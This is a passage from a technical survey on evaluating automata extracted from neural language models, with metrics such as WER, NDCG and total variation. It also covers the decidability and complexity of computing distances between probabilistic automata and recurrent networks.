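Problem 1 shows why NDCG₅ needs a baseline. The one-state automaton that the algorithm accepted at a tolerance of 0.1 ignores the prefix, yet its NDCG₅ is 0.891. Against that baseline, the scores of 0.892 for ALERGIA, 0.897 for the n-gram model and 0.909 for the spectral WFA are poor.

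### Tomita grammars and unbounded histories

The Tomita grammars are seven small formal languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that researchers often use to test automata learning. Weiss and colleagues turned the automaton for each into a PDFA that stops with probability 0.05 in every state, and gives 0 a higher probability than 1 in accepting states and a lower one in the rest. Their algorithm extracted a PDFA from each of the seven networks in about a minute, and each had the same structure as the original, with two to five states. All seven extracted PDFAs had a WER of 0 and an NDCG of 1. The n-gram models' WER ranged from 0 to 0.165.

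They also designed three languages that no n-gram model can represent, because the next-token distribution depends on the whole prefix:

* Language 1 cycles through nine states whatever the symbols are. It prefers 1 in three of the states and 0 in the rest.
* Language 2 cycles through five states in the same way, and each state prefers a different one of five symbols.
* Language 3 has four states and keeps track of whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. It prefers 1 if both are odd, and 0 otherwise.

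The table shows WER followed by NDCG₂:

| Language | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.129 / 0.966 | 0.004 / 0.999 |
| 2 | 0 / 1 | 0.002 / 1 | 0.120 / 0.940 | 0.023 / 0.979 |
| 3 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0.189 / 0.991 | 0.020 / 0.999 |

The PDFA method again recovered the exact structure of all three automata. ALERGIA scored nearly as well but did not recover the structure of any of them. Its automata have 56, 25 and 47 states instead of 9, 5 and 4, and the spectral WFAs with the best WER have 80, 49 and 44. A method can therefore score well without finding the right automaton.

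Perfect scores do not show that the probabilities are right. Weiss and colleagues claim only that the PDFAs' probabilities are within the tolerance of 0.1. In language 3, some states give 0 and 1 probabilities of 0.525 and 0.425, and the others give the reverse, so the two kinds of state differ by exactly 0.1. The algorithm could tell them apart only because the difference was slightly larger in the network.

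### Where the two scores disagree

On eight of the ten SPiCe problems, WER and NDCG rank the four methods in the same order. On problem 0, the PDFA has a better WER than the n-gram model (0.084 against 0.096) but a worse NDCG (0.987 against 0.991). Either the symbols that the n-gram model wrongly ranked first were closer in probability to the network's top symbol, or it ranked the remaining symbols better, but the published averages do not show which. On problem 2, the order of the spectral and n-gram models also differs between the two metrics, but their NDCG scores differ by only 0.001, which could be chance.

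The disagreement is much larger for the n-gram models of the unbounded-history languages. The model for language 3 has the highest WER of the three, 0.189, but also the best NDCG, 0.991.

One can calculate why. If a model swaps the two most likely tokens, which have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the reference, NDCG₂ falls by

0.369 · (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁ + 0.631 p₂).

In language 3, where the two symbols have probabilities of 0.525 and 0.425, swapping them lowers NDCG₂ for that prediction by 0.047. In language 1, where one symbol is about five times as likely as the other, a swap lowers it by 0.26. With only two symbols and an unlikely end symbol, every wrong first choice is such a swap, so the overall NDCG₂ should be 1 minus the product of the WER and this reduction. This gives 0.966 for language 1 and 0.991 for language 3, which match the reported values.

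The n-gram model of language 3 appears to fail when measured by WER. With n = 6, it predicts from the last five symbols, which contain almost no information about whether the earlier counts were odd or even. The automaton gives 1 the highest probability at 22.9% of its decisions, so a model that always predicted 0 would have a WER of 0.229. The n-gram model can do better only at the start of a string, while its window covers the whole prefix. If it is right about all prefixes of up to four symbols and otherwise predicts 0, its WER should be 0.186, close to the reported 0.189.

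The high NDCG is correct, however. A model that predicts 0 and 1 with probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.45 in every state misses the structure of language 3, but its next-token TV from the language is only 0.025 in three of the four states and 0.075 in the other.

### Recent measures of agreement

Nguyen measures how often a transformer's most likely token is also the most likely according to n-gram statistics of its training data. This agreement rate is 1 minus WER, apart from the treatment of ties. His main measure is total variation distance, and he adds the agreement rate because it is easier to interpret. The agreement was 79% for a transformer with 160 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, and 68% in a similar experiment with Wikipedia text. These numbers are not comparable to those for an extracted automaton, which has to predict without access to the transformer's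 output. Nguyen uses a large set of n-gram rules, which keep, drop or average over different tokens of the context, and for each context he picks the rule that comes closest to the transformer's prediction.

Agreement on the next token also has a practical use in speculative decoding, where a method that needs little compute proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. In *AdaSpark* (2026), the proposals come from n-grams and a small drafting network. One language model accepted 70% of the tokens that both had proposed, 30% of those proposed only by the n-grams, and 24% of those proposed only by the network. The n-grams' share of the accepted tokens depended heavily on the text: it was 7.7% on a set of chat conversations and 47.3% on a benchmark of long documents.

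*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) instead calculates the correlation between the log-probabilities that language models and n-grams give to the same words. Correlation takes more of the probabilities into account than a ranking does, but it can also be perfect for different models. For example, squaring the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The logarithms of the two sets have a correlation of exactly 1, although the TV is 0.16.

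High accuracy can also hide a structural error in a transformer. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports per-token accuracy for transformers trained on three languages defined by automata. Accuracy was perfect for two languages and at most 98.3% for the third. The transformer's internal vectors clearly separated the automaton's states for the first two languages, but vectors from different states were mixed together for the third.

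Some researchers reject such scores. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) objects that measuring accuracy treats a language model as a classifier, although it is a probability distribution. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) calls next-symbol accuracy a proxy and uses KL divergence instead. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares transformers with a hierarchical n-gram model by their loss on the last token of a sequence, which, like KL divergence, depends on the probabilities.

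These objections are convincing when both models define proper distributions, and they also apply to the PDFAs of Weiss and colleagues. These PDFAs average the network's softmax outputs, so they never assign probability 0 and KL(network||PDFA) stays finite. Weiss and colleagues needed WER and NDCG to include the spectral WFAs in the comparison, but they could also have reported the KL divergence for the PDFAs.

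## Computing distances between two automata

There are three questions to ask about the distance between two automata: whether it is 0, whether it exceeds a given number (the threshold question), and what it is to within a given error. These can differ greatly in difficulty. For the total variation distance (TV) between two PFAs, an algorithm can test in polynomial time whether the distance is 0 and can approximate the distance to any accuracy, but no algorithm can answer every threshold question.

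The results below assume that the weights are fractions, which a program can store exactly, and that the PFAs are tight.

### Equality

Two automata can look different and still define the same distribution. For example, suppose an automaton always starts in state 1 and stops with probability 1/2 in each of its two states. If it doesn't stop, it emits an a. From state 1 it then moves to either state with equal probability, and from state 2 it always returns to state 1. This automaton defines the same distribution as P, but comparing the two string by string would never end.

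Linear algebra makes the comparison finite. Run both automata side by side and put their state probabilities into one vector, with a minus sign for the second automaton. For P and its copy, the vectors after zero, one and two letters are

(1, −1, 0), (1/2, −1/4, −1/4) and (1/4, −3/16, −1/16).

Multiplying such a vector by the stopping probabilities gives the difference between the probabilities that the two automata assign to that string. The third vector is 1/8 times the first plus 1/4 times the second. Reading a letter is a linear operation, so all later vectors are also combinations of the first two. The first two vectors give a difference of 0, so the difference is 0 for every string.

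In general, the method extends each vector by each symbol and keeps the result only if it is not a linear combination of the vectors already kept. If the automata have n states in total, it keeps at most n vectors. If all of these give a difference of 0, the automata are equal. Otherwise, the method finds a string of fewer than n symbols on which they differ. It also works with negative weights.

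Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi give an equality test in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, based on a 1961 method by Schützenberger. The test's running time is proportional to the number of symbols times the cube of the automata's combined size, counting both states and transitions. The best earlier bound they knew of had a fourth power.

The method works because any linear combination of zeros is 0. It can't handle inequalities, since a linear combination of negative numbers may be positive. *The Big-O Problem* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) recalls that no algorithm can decide whether one WFA's value is at most another's on every string, even if one WFA gives every string the same value. TV depends on this kind of comparison because it adds up the differences on the strings to which one model gives more probability than the other.

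### The L2 distance

The L2 distance is the square root of Σ (P(w) − Q(w))². Expanding the square gives

Σ P(w)² − 2 Σ P(w)Q(w) + Σ Q(w)².

Each of the three sums adds products of two automata's values. A product automaton computes these products. It has a state for every pair of states, one from each automaton, and it multiplies the weights of transitions with the same symbol. The sum of its values over all strings is α(I − M)⁻¹β, which uses the same matrix inverse that gives prefix probabilities.

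For the one-letter models, each product automaton has a single state. Σ P(w)² is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, Σ Q(w)² is 1/5, and Σ P(w)Q(w) is 1/4. The squared distance is 1/3 + 1/5 − 2 · 1/4 = 1/30, so the distance is about 0.183.

The method works equally well when a string has many paths. For the two-state PFA from the first section and the two-state deterministic automaton that came closest to it in KL divergence, the three sums are 17/147, 2/17 and 3/25. The squared distance is therefore 17/147 − 4/17 + 3/25, or about 0.00035, and the distance is about 0.019. The method also works with negative weights, as long as the sums converge. The noisy copy of P is 0.0125 from P.

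Expanding (P(w) − Q(w))⁴ gives products of four values, which require products of four automata. The same approach works for every even power, but the computation grows steeply with the power. For arbitrary automata, Cortes and colleagues give a bound that grows as the 6th power of the automata's combined size for squares and as the 12th power for fourth powers. The bound is much lower for unambiguous automata, which have at most one successful path for each string and include all PDFAs. For these, a single product automaton suffices for every even power, and only its weights change from term to term.

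### Odd powers

The expansion fails for odd powers. The cube of |P(w) − Q(w)| is either (P(w) − Q(w))³ or its negative, depending on which model gives w more probability, and a product automaton cannot apply the right sign to each string. The expansion also fails for TV, which is half the sum of the first powers of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings.

An efficient method is unlikely to exist. Cortes and colleagues credit Lyngsø and Pedersen with a proof that computing the sum of absolute differences or the maximum difference is NP-hard, even for automata without cycles. Cortes and colleagues extend the proof to all odd powers of the absolute differences. The proof reduces the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, the largest set of vertices in which every two are connected, to computing the distance.

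The proof constructs an automaton that reads lists of vertices and has one branch for each vertex. A vertex's branch accepts a list if the vertex is on it and is connected to every other vertex on it. Each accepting branch adds 1 to the list's value, so a list of the vertices in a clique of size k has the value k. Conversely, a list with the value k contains k vertices that are all connected to each other, so the highest value is the size of the largest clique.

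Now let a_j be the unknown number of lists with the value j, and compare the automaton with one that gives every list the same value i. The sum of cubed differences is Σ a_j |i − j|³. For a graph with n vertices, taking i = 0, 1, …, n gives n + 1 equations for n + 1 unknowns. Cortes and colleagues prove that these have a unique solution, if necessary after adding a vertex connected to all the others. A fast method for cubes would thus find the largest clique. (The automata still need normalising to become distributions, which they say causes no difficulty.)

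The same equations are nearly useless when the distances are squared. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every equation depends only on Σ a_j, Σ j·a_j and Σ j²·a_j, so the equations give at most these three numbers about the graph, however large it is.

Cortes and colleagues also conjectured that computing odd powers or the maximum difference is undecidable. The conjecture is false for the maximum difference, at least for tight PFAs. The equality test finds a string on which two unequal models differ by some amount d. One can then calculate a length beyond which all strings together have probability below d under both models, so none of them can have a larger difference. That leaves finitely many strings to check. For P and Q, the difference on the empty string is 1/6, and strings of five or more letters have a total probability of at most 32/243, or about 0.13, so checking the five shortest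 strings is enough. This method doesn't work for TV because the long strings, however rare, still contribute to the sum.

### The threshold question for total variation

Kiefer proved in 2018 that no algorithm can take any two PFAs and any fraction τ and decide whether the TV between the PFAs is greater than τ. He proved this by reducing another undecidable problem to this one.

That problem concerns acceptors, which are automata that read strings instead of generating them. An acceptor moves at random between its states as it reads a string w, and A(w) is the probability that it ends in an accepting state and so accepts w. No algorithm can decide, for every acceptor, whether it accepts some string with probability above 1/2.

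Given an acceptor with k letters, Kiefer builds two generators. Both emit each letter with probability 1/(2k) at every step, so they continue with probability 1/2 whatever has happened before. They differ only in how they end. The first emits one of two closing symbols, + or #, with equal probability. The second keeps track of the acceptor's state while it emits letters, and closes with + if that state is accepting and with − if not. If c is the probability (1/(2k))^m of emitting the m letters of w, the generators' probabilities are:

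| String | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| w followed by # | c/4 | 0 |
| w followed by + | c/4 | c · A(w)/2 |
| w followed by − | 0 | c · (1 − A(w))/2 |

The second generator gives w+ more probability than the first exactly when A(w) is above 1/2.

Let L be the set of all strings that end in + or #. The first generator always produces a string in L. The second does so with probability s, which can be found by solving linear equations. The total variation distance between the two generators is therefore at least 1 − s.

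If no string has an acceptance probability above 1/2, the first generator gives every string in L at least as much probability as the second does, and gives every string outside L probability 0. L therefore maximizes the first generator's probability minus the second's, and the TV is exactly 1 − s. If A(w) is above 1/2 for some w, removing w+ from L increases this difference by c · (A(w)/2 − 1/4), so the TV is greater than 1 − s. No algorithm can decide whether the TV exceeds 1 − s, because it would also decide whether the acceptor accepts some string with probability above 1/2, which is undecidable.

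The thresholds 0 and 1 are exceptions. A TV above 0 means the automata define different distributions. A TV of 1 means no string has positive probability under both, and one can check this by searching the product automaton for a path to a state where both can stop. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) solves the harder version with infinite strings, also in polynomial time.

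### "At least" instead of "greater than"

Kiefer's proof leaves open whether an algorithm can decide if the TV is at least τ. In his construction the TV is never below 1 − s, so the answer is yes for every acceptor. Chen and Kiefer had shown that the problem is NP-hard. It is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

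The question still seems to be open. Chistikov and colleagues listed it as unsolved in the final 2022 version of their paper. (They ask whether the TV is below a threshold, which only reverses the answer.) *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) still cites Kiefer's 2018 paper for the limits on what is decidable for hidden Markov models.

### Approximating total variation

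One can approximate the TV between two PFAs to any accuracy by adding up the differences in probability for all strings up to a sufficient length. This doesn't contradict Kiefer's theorem. Suppose a program computes increasingly accurate approximations to decide whether the TV is above τ. If it is, the error eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the TV and τ, and the program can stop and output yes. If the TV equals τ, every approximation leaves both answers possible, so the program never stops.

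The gap between the TV and 1 − s can be extremely small. Suppose an acceptor has a two-letter alphabet and accepts only one string with probability above 1/2, a string of twenty letters with acceptance probability 0.51. The TV then exceeds 1 − s by 5 · 10^-15. No formula can give a lower bound on the gap for every acceptor, because a program could use that bound to decide when to stop searching for such a string. This matters little for judging whether an automaton is a good substitute for another model, since nobody needs to know whether a TV is exactly 0.1 or larger by 10^-15.

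The approximation's running time is a more practical problem. A PFA with 30 states that tosses a coin at each step and stops only after 30 heads in a row generates strings that average about two billion letters, so listing all strings up to that length is infeasible.

Kiefer gives an algorithm that uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time (the complexity class PSPACE). It uses the fact that 1 − TV is the probability that P generates a string to which Q gives more probability, plus the probability that Q generates one to which P gives at least as much. The algorithm analyses a machine that generates a random string and updates both models' probabilities for it letter by letter, without storing the string. Rounding errors can change which probability comes out larger, but only when the two are nearly equal, so they hardly affect the result. The algorithm doesn't sample any strings,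 because a general theorem about counting in polynomial memory gives the probability of each outcome of the comparison.

A much faster algorithm is unlikely if the error bound can be tiny. Kiefer starts from a nondeterministic automaton with s states over k letters and asks how many strings of length n it rejects. He constructs two PFAs whose TV is a known number plus this count divided by (ks)^n. Approximating the TV to within a third of 1/(ks)^n is therefore enough to determine the exact count. This counting problem is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as NP-hard problems and probably much harder.

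The proof requires an error that shrinks exponentially as n grows. Kiefer states the result for an error bound written in binary because even such a small number is short in binary. The result does not rule out fast approximation to within 0.01. For PFAs without cycles, he gives a sampling algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the automata and the inverse of the error.

TV can be approximated because strings beyond some length have negligible total probability. Other measures can still depend on these strings. Chistikov and colleagues study the largest ratio between two models' probabilities for the same string, which matters in differential privacy. They show that no algorithm can approximate this ratio for arbitrary PFAs, or even decide whether it is finite. Their construction resembles Kiefer's, but it allows a generator to start again after an accepted string. Each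 repetition of a string with an acceptance probability above 1/2 then multiplies the ratio, so the ratio grows without limit while the probabilities approach zero.

### Automata without cycles

A PFA without cycles generates only finitely many strings, so both versions of the threshold question are decidable. Kiefer shows that both are PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time program answers correctly more than half of the time. The margin above half can be so small that detecting it may take exponentially many runs, which makes it of little use in practice.

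Computing TV exactly is also hard for deterministic automata. According to *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (2024), it is already hard for two models that choose each of n tokens independently, with probabilities that depend on the position. These models are the simplest kind of PDFA without cycles. The result implies that approximating TV closely enough is hard too, because the TV of two such models is a fraction whose denominator can be bounded in advance, so a sufficiently close approximation gives the exact value. Kiefer knew of no hardness result for approximating TV between deterministic automata.

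TV can be approximated efficiently for deterministic automata without cycles. In *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance*, Feng, Liu and Liu (2023) give an algorithm for Markov chains of n steps, which they note are equivalent to such automata. The algorithm guarantees a result between (1 − ε)TV and TV, in time that grows polynomially with n and 1/ε. This is a stronger guarantee than a fixed error of 0.01, which is too large to be useful when TV is 0.0001.

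The total variation (TV) distance between P and Q depends only on how the ratio P(w)/Q(w) is distributed. The algorithm therefore goes through the positions one by one and keeps a table of ratios and their probabilities. The number of different ratios can double with every token, so the algorithm merges ratios that are nearly equal.

Fu extends this kind of guarantee to mixtures of Markov chains, in which a hidden random choice at the start determines which chain generates the whole string, so a string can have one path in each chain. The running time grows roughly as (n/ε)^(2K), where K is the total number of chains in the two models, so the method is practical only for very few chains.

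### Exact KL divergence

The journal article by Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), *On the Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata*, shows how to compute the KL divergence exactly for unambiguous automata. The algorithm works on the product automaton, but replaces each weight with a pair of numbers. If a transition has probability p in the first automaton and q in the second, one can use the pair (p, p log₂(p/q)). The rules for combining pairs are

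(x₁, y₁) + (x₂, y₂) = (x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂)

(x₁, y₁) · (x₂, y₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁y₂ + x₂y₁).

Multiplying the pairs along a path gives P(w) and P(w) log₂(P(w)/Q(w)). Adding up the results for all paths gives 1 and KL(P||Q).

For the one-letter models, the pair for the letter a is (0.5, −0.2075) and the pair for stopping is (0.5, 0.2925). Summing over all numbers of repetitions of a gives (2, −0.830). Multiplying this by the pair for stopping gives (1, 0.170), whose second component is the known divergence.

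Cortes and colleagues add up the weights of all the paths in an automaton with cycles using a generalised form of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which normally finds the shortest routes between all points in a network. The generalised algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the product automaton's size. An approximate version needs much less memory, and they report that their algorithms are practical for very large automata. For deterministic automata, the expected counts γ from the section on KL divergence give the same result.

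We can also decide here whether the divergence exceeds a given threshold. The divergence is a sum of logarithms of fractions, each multiplied by a fraction, so the comparison reduces to comparing two whole numbers. For example, KL(P||Q) is log₂(9/8), which exceeds 0.17 only if 9^100 exceeds 2^317. Since 9^100 is slightly smaller than 2^317, the divergence is just below 0.17.

The algorithm fails if a string can have several paths, because the logarithm of a sum of path probabilities is not a sum of logarithms along the paths. KL(P||Q) is the cross-entropy −Σ P(w) log₂ Q(w) minus the entropy of P. If only the automaton for P is ambiguous, the cross-entropy can still be computed, because it takes the logarithm only of Q. For the two-state PFA and its deterministic approximation, the cross-entropy is exactly 2 + (1/3)log₂ 5 + (4/3)log₂(5/2), or 4.5365 bits. The PFA's entropy, found by summing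 an infinite series numerically, is 4.4923 bits. The difference is the divergence of 0.044 bits found earlier.

The cross-entropy is enough to choose between unambiguous approximations of the same PFA, since the PFA's entropy is the same in each comparison. In *Kullback-Leibler Distance between Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars and Probabilistic Finite Automata*, Nederhof and Satta derive a closed formula for the cross-entropy when the first model is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which can generate nested structures that no finite automaton can.

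If both PFAs are ambiguous, it is hard even to tell whether the divergence is finite, that is, whether the second PFA can generate every string that the first can. Checking this in both directions would decide whether two nondeterministic automata accept the same strings, which is PSPACE-hard. If the divergence is finite, one can approximate it, as with TV, by summing the contributions of all strings up to some length. This works because the logarithm of the probability ratio grows at most linearly with length, while the probability of long strings falls exponentially.

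Computing the Hellinger affinity Σ √(P(w)Q(w)) does not require the pairs. Cortes and colleagues compute it for unambiguous automata by taking the square root of every weight in the product automaton. The TV lies between 1 − affinity and √(1 − affinity²). For P and Q, the affinity is 0.966, so the TV is between 0.034 and 0.259, and its true value is 0.194. These bounds are loose, but they can be computed in polynomial time, even for deterministic automata whose exact TV is infeasible to compute.

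The table shows how the difficulty of computing a distance depends on the type of automaton. "Polynomial" refers to the running time, and TV is approximated to within an error written in binary.

| | PDFAs | PFAs without cycles | All PFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| L2 distance, any fixed even power | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Maximum difference | computable | computable, NP-hard | computable, NP-hard |
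| Is TV greater than τ? | #P-hard | PP-complete | undecidable |
| Is TV at least τ? | #P-hard | PP-complete | apparently open |
| Approximating TV | #P-hard, in PSPACE | #P-hard, in PSPACE | #P-hard, in PSPACE |
| KL divergence | exact formula, polynomial | computable | can be approximated if finite; finiteness is PSPACE-hard |
| Largest probability ratio | finiteness is polynomial | computable | cannot be approximated |

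## Computing distances between an automaton and a neural network

The equality test for two automata works because reading a symbol is a linear operation, so checking a few vectors is enough to determine whether the automata agree on all strings. A neural network applies a nonlinear function at every step. For some classes of networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the network's distribution is the same as that of the one-state model P, even though an algorithm can approximate the total variation distance (TV) between them to any accuracy.

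The negative results apply to recurrent networks with ReLU units, rational weights and unlimited precision. Besides the result on tightness from the first section, Chen and colleagues proved in 2017 that no algorithm can decide whether two such networks define the same distribution, or whether one gives any string a probability above a given number. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) repeats the result on equality as a textbook theorem.

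### A recurrent network as a computer

The proofs rely on a 1995 construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, in which a recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts.

The network stores the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the machine's current position. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) describe in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* how a stack of bits fits into a single hidden unit. Each bit becomes a digit of a fraction in base 4, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64.

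Pushing a bit b onto the stack changes the unit's value from x to (x + b)/4, and popping a bit b changes it from x to 4x − b. The top bit is 1 if x is at least 1/4 and 0 if x is at most 1/12. Values in between never occur, so the network can read the top bit by computing 6x − 1/2 and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units can do the clipping, because the clipped value of y is ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1).

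Chen and colleagues note that 886 hidden units are enough to simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per network step. One unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 when it halts. A language model makes a prediction after every token and gets no extra time to compute between tokens, so the simulation advances one step with each token, regardless of which token it is.

### Equality is undecidable

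Marzouk and de la Higuera use this construction to compare a network with a PDFA. Their PDFA is the one-letter model P. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any Turing machine and build a network over the letter a that simulates it.
2. Let the score for another a equal the halting unit, and let the score for the end symbol be 0.
3. While the machine runs, both scores are 0, so the network continues with probability 1/2, exactly like P.
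4. If the machine halts after T letters, the score for a rises to 1. The softmax in this paper uses powers of 2 instead of e, so the network now continues with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3.

If the halting unit stays at 1, the network behaves like P for the first T letters and like Q from then on. The network has the same distribution as P if and only if the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided equality would also decide halting.

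Chen and colleagues had used nearly the same network in their proof for two networks, where the second network computes P. Since P is also an automaton, their proof already covered the comparison with a PDFA.

The result holds even for tight networks, which give infinite strings a total probability of zero. The network in the construction is tight because its stopping probability is always 1/2 or 1/3, so strings of n letters or more have a total probability of at most (2/3)^n. The 2020 paper states the theorem for networks in general, while Marzouk and de la Higuera's slides *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (2021) state the stronger version, for tight networks.

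Since a distance is 0 only for identical distributions, Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no algorithm can exactly compute any distance between a PDFA and such a network. The same reasoning applies to KL divergence.

Word error rate (WER) can be 0 between two different models, so it requires a slightly different network. This network starts out as Q, for which another a is the most likely next symbol. When the machine halts, the network adds 2 to the score of the end symbol, which makes that symbol the most likely. The WER between this network and Q is 0 if and only if the machine never halts.

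It is also undecidable whether a network is equal to some one-state automaton. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the smallest number of hidden units that a given distribution requires, and their proof shows that no algorithm can even decide whether that number is zero. A network without hidden units predicts the same next-token distribution after every prefix, so it is a one-state PDFA.

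Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equality is also undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which LSTMs and GRUs use.

### How large the undecidable differences are

The distances in this proof are either 0 or, for machines that run for a long time, extremely small. If the machine halts after T letters and the halting unit stays at 1, P and the network first differ after the prefix a^T, which has probability 2^−T, and from there they differ as P and Q do. The TV is therefore 2^−T · 7/36, and KL(P||network) is 2^−T · 0.170 bits. For a machine that halts after 100 steps, the TV is about 1.5 · 10^−31.

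This makes the TV distance easy to approximate. To find it to within 0.001, we can run the network for eight letters. If the machine has not halted by then, the distance is below 0.001, so 0 is a close enough estimate.

If a network and an automaton differ, one can always prove it by finding a string to which they give different probabilities, but checking strings cannot in general prove that they are equal. When Weiss and colleagues compare an automaton with a network on sampled strings and find no disagreement, they therefore have evidence that the two are equal, but not proof. For ReLU networks of unlimited precision, no procedure could prove equality in every case where it holds.

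### The maximum difference

Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that, given a tight recurrent network with any computable activation function, a tight PFA and a number c above 0, an algorithm can decide whether the two models' probabilities for some string differ by more than c.

As with two PFAs, checking finitely many strings is enough. The algorithm goes through the strings one by one, adding up each model's probabilities, and answers yes if it finds a string whose two probabilities differ by more than c. Once both sums have reached 1 − c, no remaining string can have a difference above c, so the algorithm answers no. For P and Q with c = 0.2, both sums reach 0.8 after four strings, because strings of four or more letters have a total probability of 1/16 under P and 16/81 under Q.

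The algorithm requires a guarantee that the network is tight, which it cannot check itself. Without that guarantee, the question is undecidable. This follows from the network that Chen and colleagues use to prove that tightness is undecidable. After t letters, while the machine is still running, their network stops with probability 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))). This probability falls so quickly that no string has a probability above 0.12. If the machine halts after T letters, the score of the end symbol starts to rise and overtakes the score of the letter a after about 3T letters. A string of about that length then has a probability of at least 0.25.

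A one-letter automaton that stops with probability 1/100 at every step gives no string a probability above 0.01. The maximum difference between the probabilities that this automaton and the network give to the same string is above 0.2 if and only if the machine halts.

Even with the guarantee, nobody can say in advance how long the enumeration will take. If the machine halts, Chen and colleagues' network is tight, but strings of up to T letters together have less than 15% of the probability, so the enumeration has to include longer strings. The longest halting time of machines with a given number of states grows faster than any computable function of that number. Chen and colleagues conclude that no computable function of a tight network's size bounds the length of its most likely string.

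This problem does not arise if the stopping probability at every step is at least some known δ > 0. Strings of n or more tokens then have a total probability of at most (1 − δ)^n, which can be computed in advance.

### Strings of limited length

Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the threshold question for the maximum difference is still NP-hard even when only strings up to a given length are considered. They prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold.

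With n variables, a string of n bits describes an assignment. Their network has no memory. With one of their possible settings, it emits 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 each and stops with probability 0.2. The PFA chooses one of the k clauses at random and emits bits with the same probabilities, while its state records whether the bits so far satisfy the clause. After n bits it stops with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.2 if they do not. If an assignment satisfies N of the k clauses, the two models' probabilities for the string differ by

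0.4^n · 0.6 · N/k.

The maximum difference therefore determines the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For example, the string 0010 satisfies both "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₂ or x₃ or x₄", and its probabilities differ by 0.0154. A string that satisfies only one of these clauses, such as 0000, has a difference of 0.0077, so a threshold of 0.01 separates the two cases. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives a general formula for the threshold.

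Longer strings have smaller differences in this construction, so the question is just as hard without the length limit. It is also hard at finite precision, since the network only needs the scores 1, 1 and 0.

However, the difficulty in this proof comes from finding the most probable string of the PFA, because every string has many paths through the PFA. The neural network doesn't add to the difficulty, since a network without memory is a one-state PDFA. The result leaves open whether comparing a network with a PDFA is any easier.

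It is not, which follows from another theorem by Chen and colleagues. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tight network gives some string of length at most N a probability above c, where N is polynomial in the network's size. We can compare the network with a PDFA that always generates the string a^(N+1). This PDFA gives every string of length at most N probability 0, so the maximum difference over these strings is the highest probability the network gives any of them.

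Equality over strings of limited length is harder still. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is EXP-hard to decide whether a network and a PDFA agree on all strings of up to m letters, so some cases require time exponential in the number of digits of m. They use the same network as for unlimited length, which agrees with P on all these strings if and only if the machine does not halt within m steps. A limit of a billion has only ten digits, but in general no method of finding out what a program does in a billion steps is much faster than running it.

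### Total variation distance

The enumeration also works for TV. It continues until the strings seen so far have total probability at least 1 − e under both models. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over these strings is then at most e below the TV, because the remaining strings contribute at most (e + e)/2 = e. This works for any two tight models whose string probabilities can be computed, including LSTMs and transformers.

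For P and Q with e = 0.01, the twelve shortest strings are enough. Half the sum of their differences is 0.1907, and the remaining strings can add at most 0.0040. The TV is therefore between 0.1907 and 0.1947, and its actual value is 0.1944. The same strings also give approximations of the L2 distance and the Hellinger affinity, since the remaining strings add at most 2e² to the squared L2 distance and at most e to the affinity.

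With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, the number of strings grows far too quickly for this method, so in practice one has to estimate the TV from samples.

Threshold questions about TV are harder here than for two PFAs. Even the threshold 0 is undecidable, since it amounts to testing whether the two distributions are equal. Thresholds between 0 and 1 are undecidable even if the automaton is a PDFA with two states, as the following construction shows.

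Let a network over the letters a and b simulate a Turing machine. Until it has emitted a b, it has these next-token probabilities:

| | a | b | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network while the machine runs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Network after the machine halts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| PDFA | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After the first b, all three probabilities are 1/3 in both models. If the machine never halts, the models differ by 0.2 after every prefix a^n, and the TV is 0.2 · (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 1/3. If it halts, the differences end at that point and the TV is below 1/3. So no algorithm can decide whether the TV is at least 1/3. This version of the question seems to be open for two PFAs.

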